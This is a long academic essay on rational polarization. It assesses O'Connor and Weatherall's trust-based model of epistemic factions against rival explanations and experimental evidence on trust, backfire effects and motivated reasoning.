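*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong post, defends the standard view. Haley either notices something word-like about the string or she doesn't, and however vague the impression is, she can estimate beforehand how often she will get it. Suppose a string feels promising two times in three when she has missed a word, and one time in three when there is none. If she finds no word, her credence in heads should then be 1/2 if the string feels promising and 1/5 if it doesn't. When these cases and those in which she finds a word are weighted by their probability, her average credence is exactly 1/2, so the foreseeable drift disappears.

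Dorst replies that people can be sensitive to something without being able to tell that they are, just as someone can be humble without knowing it. The disagreement is therefore about whether what is rational for Haley can depend on a difference she can't detect. If it can't, she should have the same credence whenever she finds no word and has the same impression of the string.

The discussion under the post adds a betting argument. In a simple version, Haley agrees to sell a $1 bet on tails after every search, at the price her credence then makes fair. A buyer would pay an average of 42 cents for bets worth 50 cents. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit such a person doesn't apply here, because it covers only bets whose terms don't depend on what she comes to believe. Haley also isn't certain to lose in any one round, but she could foresee losing on average.

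According to the post, real people may drift in this way because nobody can track every credence a perfect Bayesian would need, but they are not being rational when they do.

### What the trust rule allows people to foresee

Dorst lists O'Connor and Weatherall's models among those in which people can foresee their own drift, and whose updates are not expected to improve accuracy. For a single report, this seems wrong unless agents anti-update. An agent who discounts a report by w moves 1 − w of the way from her old credence to the one she would have if she fully trusted it. By the martingale property, her expected credence after fully trusting the report equals her old credence. If she fixes w before the report arrives, her expected credence after discounting it does too. She can expect a discounted report to make her more accurate than no report, though less accurate than a fully trusted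 one. If the results are genuine, she should expect anti-updating to make her less accurate than ignoring them.

In the earlier example, the skeptic is at .3 and the believer at .6, B succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse, and w is .6. The believer is now about to try B just once. The table shows what each expects to happen, and what someone who knew B was better would expect.

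| Who is predicting | Chance of success | Skeptic's expected credence | Believer's expected credence | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skeptic | .46 | .300 | .588 | .288 |
| The believer | .52 | .304 | .600 | .296 |
| An observer who knows B is better | .60 | .309 | .615 | .306 |

Neither agent expects its own view to shift, and each expects the other's view to move a little closer to its own. Only the observer expects the gap to grow. Because the agents themselves never expect to diverge, there is one less reason to call them irrational. The objection about the order of reports still stands, because w changes from one report to the next.

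But this also means that the trust rule doesn't explain the cases Dorst began with, since agents who follow it cannot foresee their own drift the way Cohen could. Even if Cohen knew what kind of arguments he would hear at Oxford, that wouldn't explain his drift, because a Bayesian who knew this in advance would allow for it and be little moved by hearing them.

Factions make the problem harder. If agents regard two questions as unrelated and fix their weights before each round, they have no reason to expect their own beliefs on the two to match. Yet across Weatherall and O'Connor's communities, beliefs become correlated. An agent who noticed this would be in Nathan's position. She would have to conclude that the questions were connected, or accept that her beliefs were likely to fall into a pattern that her evidence didn't support. The agents in the model never face this choice, because they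 know one another's credences but not how their community tends to divide. Many real people do know which opinions go together, and the model doesn't explain why they would keep trusting and mistrusting in the same way once they knew it produced this pattern.

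## What the argument shows and which explanations it leaves out

Weatherall and O'Connor don't need their agents to resemble real people in every respect, because their central claim is about what factions require. The argument is short:

1. In the model, factions form on unrelated questions.
2. The agents have no confirmation bias, no wish to reach a particular conclusion, no pressure to agree with one another, and no ideology or other common cause that would link the questions.
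3. So none of these is necessary for factions to form.

The conclusion follows if agents like these are possible and the factions they form are the same kind of thing as real ones. The second premise holds only if "bias" is used narrowly, so that it doesn't cover every systematic departure from Bayesian updating. Freeborn's ideal Bayesians have no bias in either sense, but the questions they consider are related to each other. None of the models described so far produces factions on unrelated questions among ideal Bayesians.

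The argument doesn't support the stronger claims that bias, motives, pressure and ideology play no part in real factions, or that mistrust is their main cause. People who have never smoked can get lung cancer, so smoking isn't necessary for it, but smoking still causes most cases. Weatherall and O'Connor accept this, and say in a footnote that they don't deny that some factions have a common cause. In their conclusion, they suggest more boldly that there may be "no underlying reason at all" why groups hold the particular beliefs they do. The model is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that any actual faction is like this.

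### How-possibly explanation

A how-possibly explanation shows that certain conditions could produce a phenomenon, without showing that they did. Weatherall and O'Connor describe their own work this way. Such an explanation is most useful against someone who thinks the phenomenon must have a particular cause. For example, a political scientist who inferred a shared ideology only from the correlation between views on climate and guns would now need further evidence.

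Almost anything is possible on some set of assumptions, however, so philosophers of science usually want more than a demonstration of possibility. They want the result to be robust, meaning that it still holds when details nobody can justify exactly change. They also want plausible assumptions and some link between the model and its target, the real cases it is supposed to help explain.

The main result is fairly robust, since factions formed at every group size and quality of evidence that Weatherall and O'Connor tried, with and without anti-updating. Zollman also notes that Axelrod's model, the bounded-confidence model and Laputa differ greatly in their details but all divide communities into groups with high trust inside and low trust between them. But in the first two, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, the modelers assumed that people are influenced less by those who differ from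 them. The agreement between the models shows that this assumption leads to division in many ways, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true.

Some of the other assumptions are plainly false. Everyone in the model communicates perfectly with everyone else and wants only the truth. Weatherall and O'Connor count the absence of ideology and political identity as a strength, because it lets them isolate the effect of trust. That is reasonable for a how-possibly explanation, but it means the model can't show how large trust's contribution is when those other factors are present.

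Zollman distinguishes two ways to test such a model against real cases. Researchers can check whether individuals behave as the model assumes, or whether groups end up as it predicts. They have done both for information cascades, using experiments in which people privately draw a few marbles from a bag, then take turns announcing which color they think is more common in it. Someone who draws two blue marbles and one red, after three others have announced "red", should reasonably announce "red" too. Later people may do the same, even if the bag is mostly blue. Groups largely behaved as predicted, but individuals did not respond exactly as the Bayesian model assumes. A model can therefore be right about groups and partly wrong about the people in them, so evidence that factions exist would not by itself show that people follow the trust rule.

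### Ideology and personality

The cognitive scientist George Lakoff, whose work Weatherall and O'Connor discuss, traces political beliefs to two metaphors for government. In his account, conservatives see government as a strict father who disciplines wayward citizens, while progressives see it as a nurturing parent who protects basically good citizens. He regards gun control, the environment, taxation, abortion and the death penalty as "manifestations of a single issue: strictness versus nurturance".

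This account is attractive because one idea covers many positions, including some that libertarianism cannot explain. A strict father might well forbid marijuana and tell the poor to work harder. So although Weatherall and O'Connor show that libertarianism doesn't fit their four beliefs, another ideology might. They reply that one can always invent an ideology that consists of whatever a faction happens to believe, but that it would explain nothing.

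Other proposed principles have exceptions. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, notes that American conservatives, who supposedly favor small government, often want to spend more on border security. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, adds that a ban on abortion is a large government intrusion into private life.

Joshi also objects more generally that a moral principle leads to a policy only when combined with factual beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. She might support a higher minimum wage, but if she thought it would put unskilled people out of work, she would oppose it for the same reason. An account of epistemic factions has to explain those factual beliefs. Lakoff's defenders could reply that people more readily accept facts that suit their ideology. That may be true, but then motivated reasoning is part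 of the explanation.

Explanations from personality have the same structure as Lakoff's, with a trait in place of the metaphor. Psychologists have linked authoritarianism, dislike of uncertainty and preference for social hierarchy to people's choice of party and their positions on issues such as gun rights. Joshi also discusses the proposal that conservatives react more strongly to threats and other negative things, as well as Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory. On Haidt's theory, liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Loyalty might explain views on immigration, and sanctity might explain views on abortion and marriage.

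Two people with the same friends and the same news can end up on different sides, and personality could explain this more easily than differences in whom they trust. But personality measures may already include the political views they are meant to explain. On Haidt's questionnaire, agreeing that chastity is an important virtue counts as a sign that a person responds to sanctity. Social conservatives value chastity anyway, and the question would miss any similar sense of sanctity that liberals may have about the environment.

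### Party leaders, group identity and conformity

Beliefs can also correlate because people take them from the same source, which is perhaps the simplest explanation. If a party leader announces positions on vaccines, guns and taxes, and supporters adopt all three, their beliefs will correlate even if nothing connects the issues. Joshi cites experiments by Geoffrey Cohen in which a party's stated position mattered far more to people than the policy's content.

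People can follow a party without bias or a wish to belong. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) proposes that people more readily believe members of their own party because they infer that those members are more likely to be right. This resembles the argument for the trust rule, except that followers accept a leader's conclusion, while Weatherall and O'Connor's agents accept only evidence.

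The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks that people often reason to protect their standing in a group. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion the group rejects. People may therefore benefit from reasoning their way to whatever the group believes. The best evidence for this is a finding by Kahan and colleagues, reported by Joshi, that people who were better with numbers tended to be *more* polarized, because they used their skill selectively.

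Conformity is a simpler motive, since a conformist need not reason toward any conclusion. In a model of conformity in science that Weatherall and O'Connor cite, agents prefer to act as their neighbors do. Suppose a doctor expects a new drug to cure an average of 0.5 more patients in every ten than the old drug her colleagues prescribe, but cares as much about matching them as about curing one more patient. She will prescribe the old drug, although she thinks the new one is better, and nobody will learn about the new one from her. If people have the same neighbors on every issue, conformity could also make their positions on different issues correlated.

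Some of these accounts are compatible with the trust rule, because the model assumes mistrust without explaining it. People might follow the rule because they reason as Weatherall and O'Connor suggest, or because they consider it disloyal to trust an opponent. The resulting factions could look the same, but in the second case factions among real people would depend on a motive, unlike those in the model.

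### Political alliances

Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2024) argue in *Strange Bedfellows* that belief systems come from political alliances rather than abstract values. According to their alliance theory, people choose allies and then try to win support for them with patchwork stories that appeal to whatever moral principles are useful, even if these conflict. Alliances differ between countries and change over time, so the contents of belief systems do too.

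The theory directly explains the incoherence that puzzles Weatherall and O'Connor. If each belief serves a different ally, one wouldn't expect a single idea to unite beliefs about climate, guns, marijuana and poverty.

Weatherall and O'Connor, who wrote before Pinsof and colleagues, are sympathetic to explanations based on alliances, but set them aside because they don't think alliances completely account for the "epistemic character" of factions. They have a point, because allies can vote together without sharing beliefs. Gun owners and oil companies, for example, could agree to back the same candidates while the gun owners went on believing that the climate was warming.

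But alliance theory partly fills the gap. A gun owner who wants to defend the oil companies can use the claim that the climate isn't warming, and may come to believe it after hearing it often enough from people on the same side. "Completely" is also too strict a test, because the trust rule doesn't completely account for factions either. Leaving alliances out is a fair way to isolate the effect of trust, but it isn't a reason to think that trust matters more.

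It would be difficult to settle whether values or alliances come first. In *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, Brandt and Cassario consider why partisans dislike particular groups. People might choose allies who share their values, or choose allies first and adopt values that justify the choice. Either would produce much the same correlations, and they conclude that most existing data can't distinguish the two explanations. The explanations make different predictions only in unusual cases, such as that of Muslims in the US, whom Americans tend to see as fairly conservative but who mostly vote for Democrats.

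### What each explanation predicts

The trust rule leaves it largely to chance which beliefs end up together, whereas each of the other explanations makes some prediction about this.

| Explanation | What determines which beliefs go together | Evidence that would favor it over the trust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | What the ideology implies | People with the same ideology hold the same bundle everywhere, and one can predict which side they will take on a new issue |
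| Personality | People's traits | Traits predict later beliefs, even among people who have had no contact with each other |
| Party cues | The leaders' positions | Followers change their minds when a leader does, without new evidence |
| Identity protection | Which beliefs mark membership of the group | Skilled reasoners disagree more, but only on issues that mark membership |
| Conformity | What neighbors say and do | People act differently when their neighbors can't see them |
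| Alliances | Which groups are allies | A new alliance changes several beliefs at once, in ways that help the new ally |

A common cause such as personality should produce the same bundle of beliefs wherever it operates. If bundles varied from country to country, that would count against such a cause, but it wouldn't show that trust was the cause, because alliances and party leaders' positions vary too. Evidence that bundles vary independently of both would make a stronger case for trust, but it would be hard to establish. It would be easier to test the mechanism directly, by checking whether people discount evidence on one subject after learning that its source disagrees with them on another.

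### Would correcting individual bias end factions?

An essay in the online publication Phenomenal World distinguishes individual problems, which arise because people choose badly and which better education may solve, from structural problems, which arise even though people choose sensibly. In overfishing, for example, each fisher benefits from catching more fish, but together they empty the sea. The solution to a structural problem is to change the choices people face, such as by fining fishers who overfish. The essay argues that polarization is a structural problem and that teaching people to reason better would therefore be a mistake.

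The agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's model form factions without confirmation bias, so curing people of confirmation bias would not be guaranteed to end factions. It might still do a great deal of good if confirmation bias is one of the causes of real factions. Zollman suggests that, because simple models can produce polarization, social dynamics may be more to blame for it than individual psychology. The model doesn't support that comparison, because simple models of biased agents can produce polarization too.

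The comparison with overfishing also fits the trust rule badly. A fisher who alone decides to catch less loses income, and the fish stock still runs out. Zoe, however, would have gained by changing her own behavior, whatever the others did. She ignored Sara's evidence and stayed wrong about two unrelated questions. If she alone had given up the rule and fully trusted Sara, three of Sara's reports would have raised her credence from .45 to .90 on the first question and from .15 to .67 on the second. And if everyone's mistrust multiplier fell below about .71, permanent factions on two questions would disappear.

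In the model, correcting how individuals judge their sources would end factions. Whether this counts as correcting a bias depends on whether one considers the trust rule rational. Outside the model, it would be riskier advice because some sources deceive.

### Should you doubt your faction's beliefs?

Joshi asks what someone should conclude if she finds that she holds one side's view on everything. In a survey Joshi cites, 406 Americans gave their opinions on nine issues, including abortion, guns, the minimum wage and policing. Opinions on each issue correlated with political identification, with correlations between .48 and .58. Joshi argues that this pattern should worry a partisan if the issues are unrelated.

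If the whole population took a difficult physics test, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would be scattered. Political opinions instead form two clusters. If one side is right about all the disputed issues, the other must be wrong about all of them, which is much worse than guessing. Joshi calls this being anti-reliable. One mistake can make a person anti-reliable on connected questions. For example, an engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every calculation about a landing wrong. It is much harder to see how anyone could be anti-reliable about abortion, wages and policing at once.

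Joshi considers several explanations a partisan might give for why the other side is wrong. Joshi rejects low intelligence because it should produce scattered errors, and distrust of experts because conservatives often agree with economists more than liberals do. Joshi thinks moral foundations are the most promising explanation. A liberal could say that concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity misleads conservatives, but a conservative could reply that liberals miss important truths. Joshi concludes that partisans who lack a good explanation should become less confident or look for the evidence that the other side relies on.

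The trust rule provides an explanation that Joshi doesn't consider. Zoe stays wrong about both of her questions because she ignores Sara, not because anything draws her toward falsehood. An entire faction could be anti-reliable in this way, but knowing this doesn't tell a partisan whether hers is. An agent in the model has one useful clue. Only agents who favor the better action test it, so a skeptic's opinion may rest on little more than her starting credence. Voters usually lack this clue because they can rarely test the policies they disagree about.

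Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. In Hedden's model, some people think independently, and each has a better than even chance of being right on any given question. The rest pick an opinion leader at random and copy all of the leader's answers. If the chance is 60 percent and there are ten questions, an independent thinker has only a 0.6 percent chance of getting all ten right. But any other particular set of answers is even less likely, so independent thinkers cluster around the truth. If there are two clusters, one of them should be the cluster around the truth. A person at the center of either cluster therefore has about a 50 percent chance of being right about everything.

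This depends on one of the clusters she knows about being the one around the truth. Suppose there are 10,000 independent thinkers and two opinion leaders with 2,000 followers each. Only about 60 of the independent thinkers will have all ten answers right. Someone who discovers that 2,000 people share her exact answers can infer that she is following a leader, but the leader's chance of being right about everything is still only 0.6 percent. Hedden acknowledges that the cluster around the truth might be small and obscure. If so, membership of a major political party is poor evidence of being in that cluster.

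Hedden and Joshi also disagree less than it seems. In Hedden's two-cluster case, the partisan's confidence in the whole bundle rises from 0.6 percent to about 50 percent, but her confidence in each disputed answer falls from 60 percent to about 50. The answers are now likely to be either all right or largely wrong. On Hedden's model too, she should therefore moderate her view on each issue unless she has other evidence about which cluster is right. Hedden thinks she may well have such evidence, including the ordinary evidence about abortion or the minimum wage.

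### Is polarization innocuous?

Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, denies that being on one side of a divide is in itself a reason to doubt one's view. Westfall also defends two habits that polarize people: looking harder for flaws in evidence against one's own view, and seeking out sources that support it.

The defense of the first starts from the fact that nobody has time to examine everything equally closely. If you know that a friend is kind and someone tells you that she did something cruel, it makes sense to check the story more carefully than you would a story about her kindness, because the surprising report is more likely to be misleading. The philosopher Emily McWilliams objects that you aren't justified in relying on favorable evidence if you overlooked flaws that a little thought would have revealed. Westfall agrees that some minimum of scrutiny is required,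 but doesn't think that scrutiny has to be equal above that level.

Whether the second habit is reasonable depends on who deserves trust. A student who learns about the causes of crime from her professors and never reads racist forums is in an information bubble, but she would understand the subject less well if she left it. Westfall concludes that what matters is whether people have good grounds for judging who is credible, and that the shape of their network doesn't determine this.

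This defense does not extend to the trust rule. Westfall distinguishes these cases from O'Connor and Weatherall's model, in which nobody scrutinizes evidence. The model's agents also fail Westfall's condition, since their first opinions are random. Westfall's argument is more useful against Weisberg's objection about the order of evidence. Westfall argues that people with limited time do better by letting what they already believe guide their scrutiny, even if their conclusions then depend on what they heard first.

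Thomas Kelly, who first defended unequal scrutiny, thinks that people who realize they have been practicing it should become less confident. Westfall disagrees, because the same process may have led one person to accept the evidence on vaccines and another to reject it, and it would be odd if both had to lose the same amount of confidence. How confident each should be depends on the evidence and on one's general view of disagreement.

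One objection is that this would excuse believers in QAnon, a set of conspiracy theories about a satanic cabal that plotted against Donald Trump. Westfall accepts that a person could in principle come to hold such beliefs reasonably, for instance after growing up in an isolated cult. But probably few actual believers had good reason to trust an anonymous poster who made extraordinary claims. Westfall also sees some benefits in polarization, since the truth doesn't always lie in the middle and moving away from the consensus may help people notice its flaws.

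Westfall's examples mostly concern one question at a time, so they don't answer Joshi's worry about bundles. A person may have excellent grounds for trusting the scientists her side relies on about the climate, but she would need separate grounds for trusting her side about guns.

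## Evidence from people

The trust rule can explain real factions only if people judge sources by shared belief, even on unrelated subjects. Weatherall and O'Connor support this claim partly with Everett Rogers's observation that ideas pass most often between people who are alike. But people who are alike also talk to each other more, so the observation is weak evidence about trust. Experiments can separate the effect of trust from that of frequent contact by controlling what participants hear and from whom.

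### Trusting like-minded people on unrelated tasks

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) built on an earlier experiment in which people valued financial assets, saw someone else's judgments and then learned who was right. Participants gave others considerable credit for correct judgments they had agreed with, but hardly any for those they had disagreed with. Marks and colleagues asked whether political agreement would affect trust in a task unrelated to politics.

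American participants, recruited online, learned about four sources that they thought were earlier participants but were actually computer programs. Sometimes they saw a source's response to a political statement, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. At other times they saw the source guess whether a colored shape was a "blap", and then whether the guess was right. Participants could not learn to recognize blaps, because blaps were a random half of the shapes. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one source guessed correctly on 80 percent of the shapes and the other on half.

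Participants then classified 120 new shapes. They could consult one of two sources about each shape, and they expected a bonus for doing well. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25 percent of the time.

| Source | Chosen, experiment 1 | Chosen, experiment 2 | Rated competence (0–100), experiment 1 | Rated competence, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, right 80% of the time | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
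| Like-minded, right half the time | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed, right 80% of the time | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed, right half the time | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded guesser as better at the task than the skilled opponent. They also chose the guesser more often, but this difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment. The samples were small (97 and 101 people). Marks and colleagues had excluded more than a third of the people who finished the learning stage, because those people could not reliably say which sources were similar to them. The results therefore describe people who had noticed which sources agreed with them.

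This is good evidence that trust can carry over from politics to an unrelated task. The political statements were mostly about causes and effects, so participants were judging sources by their factual beliefs, as the agents in the model do. Further analysis suggested that participants chose like-minded sources partly because they thought those sources were more competent. That fits the argument for the trust rule better than choosing them out of loyalty would.

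But the experiment also weakens the defense of the rule as a reasonable heuristic. That defense assumes that nobody can directly observe how reliable a source is, whereas these participants could, because they saw each source classify 20 shapes. A typical skilled source got 16 right, which favors skill over guessing by (.8/.5)^16 × (.2/.5)^4, or about 47 to 1. Someone who kept track of the answers would have had little reason to consider the source's politics.

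The participants didn't ignore their opponents either. In the first experiment, when a source they had chosen to consult disagreed with them about a shape, they changed their answer 62 percent of the time if the source was skilled and like-minded, 58 percent if it was a skilled opponent, and 42 percent if it was an opponent who was guessing. These figures may overstate trust in opponents, since they only cover cases where people had chosen to listen. Still, a permanent division in the model requires people to dismiss their opponents completely, and the participants were far from doing that.

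### Disagreement about abortion and trust about trade

*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments, with about 6,500 Americans in all, on how disagreement on one political question affects persuasion on another. In the main experiment, participants first gave their views on abortion. Most then read part of a political speech about whether the US should join the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Some of them read a version in which the speaker also took a position for or against abortion rights. A control group read nothing.

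The table shows how far support for joining differed from the control group's, in percentage points. The figures for the trade message alone follow from Bonomi's other estimates.

| What respondents read | Speaker favors joining | Speaker opposes joining |
|---|---|---|
| Trade message alone | +1.9 | −47.7 |
| Trade message and an abortion view they share | +4.4 | −48.3 |
| Trade message and an abortion view they reject | −10.9 | −27.5 |

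Both trade messages were less persuasive to people who disagreed with the speaker about abortion. The message against joining still had 58 percent of the effect it had on its own. The message in favor had the opposite of its intended effect, but it had barely persuaded anyone to begin with.

Bonomi checked whether respondents were only using the speaker's view on abortion to guess the speaker's party. The effect was at least as strong among people who identified with neither party. In a follow-up, it remained above 11 points among supporters of abortion rights who learned that the speaker had no party affiliation. The effect disappeared when the two messages came from different people, so just thinking about abortion didn't cause it. In a separate study of 2,000 people, supporters of adoption by transgender people were 8 points less likely to favor a tax proposal if the speaker also wanted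 to ban such adoptions.

Two of Bonomi's findings fit the trust rule less well. Learning that the speaker shared their view of abortion did not make respondents significantly more receptive on trade. Agents in the model always know each other's views, so it has no speaker with unknown opinions for comparison. But if people assume that an unknown speaker's views are moderately far from their own, learning that the speaker agrees with them should increase trust. Bonomi also found no effect in the other direction, from disagreement about trade or tax to opinions about abortion or adoption, whereas under the Euclidean rule, equal disagreements on two questions reduce trust equally.

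The second finding may have a Bayesian explanation. Respondents were more confident that they knew the best policy on the social questions than on the economic ones. Disagreement is evidence that a source is unreliable only to the extent that you are confident of your own answer, as the example of Jill and Ian showed. Someone with no firm view about trade therefore learns little about a speaker's reliability from hearing the speaker's view on it.

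The lack of any gain from agreement is harder to explain as an inference about reliability, and Bonomi proposes an explanation based on identity instead. In this account, a message that threatens people's moral values makes them more conscious of their cultural group, and they then move away from positions they associate with the other group.

The speakers in these experiments also gave advice rather than evidence, and a listener might reasonably think that someone with different values wants different things from a trade deal. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, agents share raw results and all benefit from the same action. A closer test of the model would have people report data on one question after revealing a factual belief about another.

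### Are the bundles arbitrary?

If the trust rule creates factions, chance should largely decide which beliefs end up together. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested whether this could happen by running the same process several times. They randomly assigned 2,271 Democrats and Republicans to ten separate online "worlds" and asked for their opinions on 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement.

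In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. Among strong partisans, the average gap between the parties was 29 percentage points in the eight worlds with it and about 10 in the two without. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another.

The statements also became correlated with each other, although they had little in common. Of the 190 pairs, 129 were significantly correlated in at least one of the eight worlds. But on average, the correlations in one world explained only 3 percent of the variation in those in another. People who thought life would be better in 100 years tended to oppose a ban on cryptocurrencies in two worlds and to support one in a third. The opinions of the first ten people to respond predicted well how the parties would later divide, with a correlation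 of .67.

A second experiment, with 2,310 people, was framed as a contest to predict which party would agree with each statement. Participants were less influenced by earlier participants, so the outcomes were more predictable. The parties' opinions in the worlds without influence predicted the outcomes better than the first ten responses did. Macy and colleagues conclude that alignments are unpredictable when social influence is stronger than a position's own appeal to each party.

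These experiments show that real people can form arbitrary bundles of opinion, the most surprising feature of the model's factions, but they do not show that the trust rule produces them. Participants saw how a party leaned but received no evidence about whether a statement was true, and many statements were matters of taste or value. Their question began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". The task was closer to following party cues than to weighing a source's evidence. The parties also existed before the experiments, as in the version of the model where fixed beliefs stand for a social identity.

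*Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) compares three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with two economic ones (on social welfare and private ownership of business), using surveys of 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. If cultural and economic conservatism had a common psychological cause, they should usually go together.

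Conservative views on culture and economics usually didn't go together, so the combination that Americans regard as normal is unusual worldwide. For each of the six pairs of attitudes, the average correlation within nations was slightly negative, ranging from −.01 to −.06. Depending on the pair, 7 to 21 percent of nations had a significant positive correlation, while 34 to 58 percent had a significant negative one. In many countries, then, people with conservative views on culture were a little more likely to be on the economic left.

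This counts against the idea that one personality trait or ideology produces the same bundle everywhere. But it is weaker evidence that bundles are arbitrary than it may seem. The correlations were so small that most of these populations had hardly any factions on these questions, though crude survey measures like these tend to make correlations look smaller than they are. The differences between countries also followed a pattern. Cultural conservatism tended to go with left-wing economics in formerly communist countries, in poorer and more traditional ones, and among people who paid little attention to politics. Malka and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation that depends on context, in which people who strongly want security favor both traditional norms and economic protection unless political debate teaches them that the two belong on opposite sides.

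Enke (2020) reports that people's policy views are correlated in a "strikingly similar fashion" throughout the Western world. Enke attributes part of the pattern to moral universalism, the extent to which people are as altruistic and trusting toward strangers as toward those close to them. The similarity doesn't settle whether bundles of views are arbitrary, because Western countries have clearly influenced one another through shared media and political movements, which could make even arbitrary bundles similar.

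Bonomi analyzed Pew Research Center survey data and found that the correlation between Americans' views on abortion and on government regulation of the economy rose from .05 in 2004 to .37 in 2019. The correlation between views on gay marriage and regulation rose from .11 to .34. Americans' personalities are unlikely to have changed enough in fifteen years to explain this, but political messages did change. By 2018, political television advertisements were about three times as likely to cover both social and economic issues as in the early 2000s. Growing mistrust could explain the rise in correlations, but so could voters copying party leaders' positions.

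All this evidence also concerns attitudes and policies more than factual beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor asked why factual beliefs on unrelated subjects are correlated, and there is less cross-national evidence about that.

### Do people ignore or reverse evidence from opponents?

One version of the trust rule predicts that people who deeply mistrust a source will ignore its evidence, and the other predicts that they will anti-update, shifting their beliefs against that evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall illustrated anti-updating with *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky's study of climate change beliefs. Cook and Lewandowsky told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. Strong supporters of free markets in the American group became less likely to accept it. In the Australian group, supporters of free markets moved toward the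 consensus, and did so more than opponents of free markets.

Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to their data and attributed the reversal to a small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists. These conservatives' reasoning resembles Dev's in the barometer example, so even a real reversal can be rational and doesn't show that people follow the anti-updating formula.

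Later researchers have struggled to find reversals of this kind. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections of false or misleading claims on 52 issues. Many of the issues they chose divided the parties, where people would be most expected to resist correction. None of the corrections made people believe the false claim more strongly.

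Guess and Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no reversal in three survey experiments either. One revisited the death penalty study by Lord and colleagues, who had relied on participants' own reports of how their opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock instead assigned people at random to read different evidence and compared their opinions afterwards. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues more generally that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information.

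If Coppock is right, persistent disagreement doesn't require much mistrust. Two groups that start far apart and move in parallel remain far apart, as the two colleagues assessing a new drug did after their first ten patients. They will agree only if a great deal of evidence reaches them and consistently supports the same conclusion. Political information rarely meets both conditions, and its small effects may also fade.

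These results are a serious problem for anti-updating as a description of ordinary people. They are less of a problem for the other version of the trust rule, because most of the experiments didn't test it. Participants typically received facts from a survey, often with a neutral source such as government statistics, rather than from a person whose opposing beliefs they knew. Someone might accept a crime figure from an official table but dismiss the same figure from an activist on the other side.

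Bonomi's respondents did know what the speaker believed, and disagreeing with the speaker greatly reduced persuasion and in one case reversed it. So people can react against a source, even though other studies failed to find backfire. But no experiment described here found people giving an opponent's evidence no weight at all, whatever that evidence was, and O'Connor and Weatherall's model requires this for permanent division without anti-updating. Real disputes may look permanent only because nobody has waited long enough, or because the evidence runs out before they are resolved.

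### Selective trust or motivated reasoning?

Suppose a conservative whose credence in some claim about climate change is .3 reads a study that favors the claim by a ratio of 4 to 1. If she fully trusted the study, she would move to .63, but she moves only to .35. She might respond in exactly this way because she doesn't want the claim to be true, or because she wants only the truth and thinks that climate scientists are unreliable.

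Many studies of climate opinion have shown that people accept congenial evidence and reject the rest. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argued that most of these findings would also occur if people were trying to be accurate but disagreed about which sources were credible. Researchers had often taken the findings as proof that people were defending a favored conclusion. The distinction matters because people who mistrust one source might listen to another, but people protecting a conclusion will resist the evidence whoever presents it.

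Asking people whom they trust does little to distinguish rational mistrust from motivated reasoning, because a person who dislikes a conclusion may decide for that reason that those who report it are unreliable. Telling the two apart requires a situation in which someone trying to be accurate would have no reason to trust one message more than another.

Thaler (2024) constructed such a situation in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants answered a factual question, such as what a crime rate was, with a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their number or that it was lower. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to estimate which.

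Suppose the message is "higher". The accurate source sends it if the true answer is above the participant's number, and the inaccurate source sends it if the answer is below. She considers these equally likely, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a Bayesian would learn nothing from it about the source. If she had thought there was a 70 percent chance that the answer was higher, a Bayesian would have been 70 percent confident that the message came from the accurate source, and greater trust in such messages would not have been a sign of motivated reasoning. Thaler's procedure removes that reason for trust, whatever the participant's initial opinion.

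Participants nonetheless thought a message more likely to be true if it favored their party's side, on subjects that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is strong evidence that motivated reasoning affects trust. People may not report their midpoints accurately, and it would be reasonable for a participant to trust a "higher" message if she really thought the answer was probably higher than the number she gave. But such errors would explain the results only if they leaned toward each party's preferred answer.

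Thaler's experiment shows that wishes can influence trust when beliefs give no grounds for it, but not that wishes explain all selective trust. The sources had no known opinions, so the experiment did not test whether people mistrust those who disagree with them.

By contrast, Marks and colleagues' experiment excludes motivated reasoning about the question itself, but not about the source. Nobody has a political stake in whether a shape is a blap, and participants expected to earn more by being right, so a wish to reach a particular conclusion about shapes cannot explain whom they trusted. They could still have wanted to think well of people who shared their politics.

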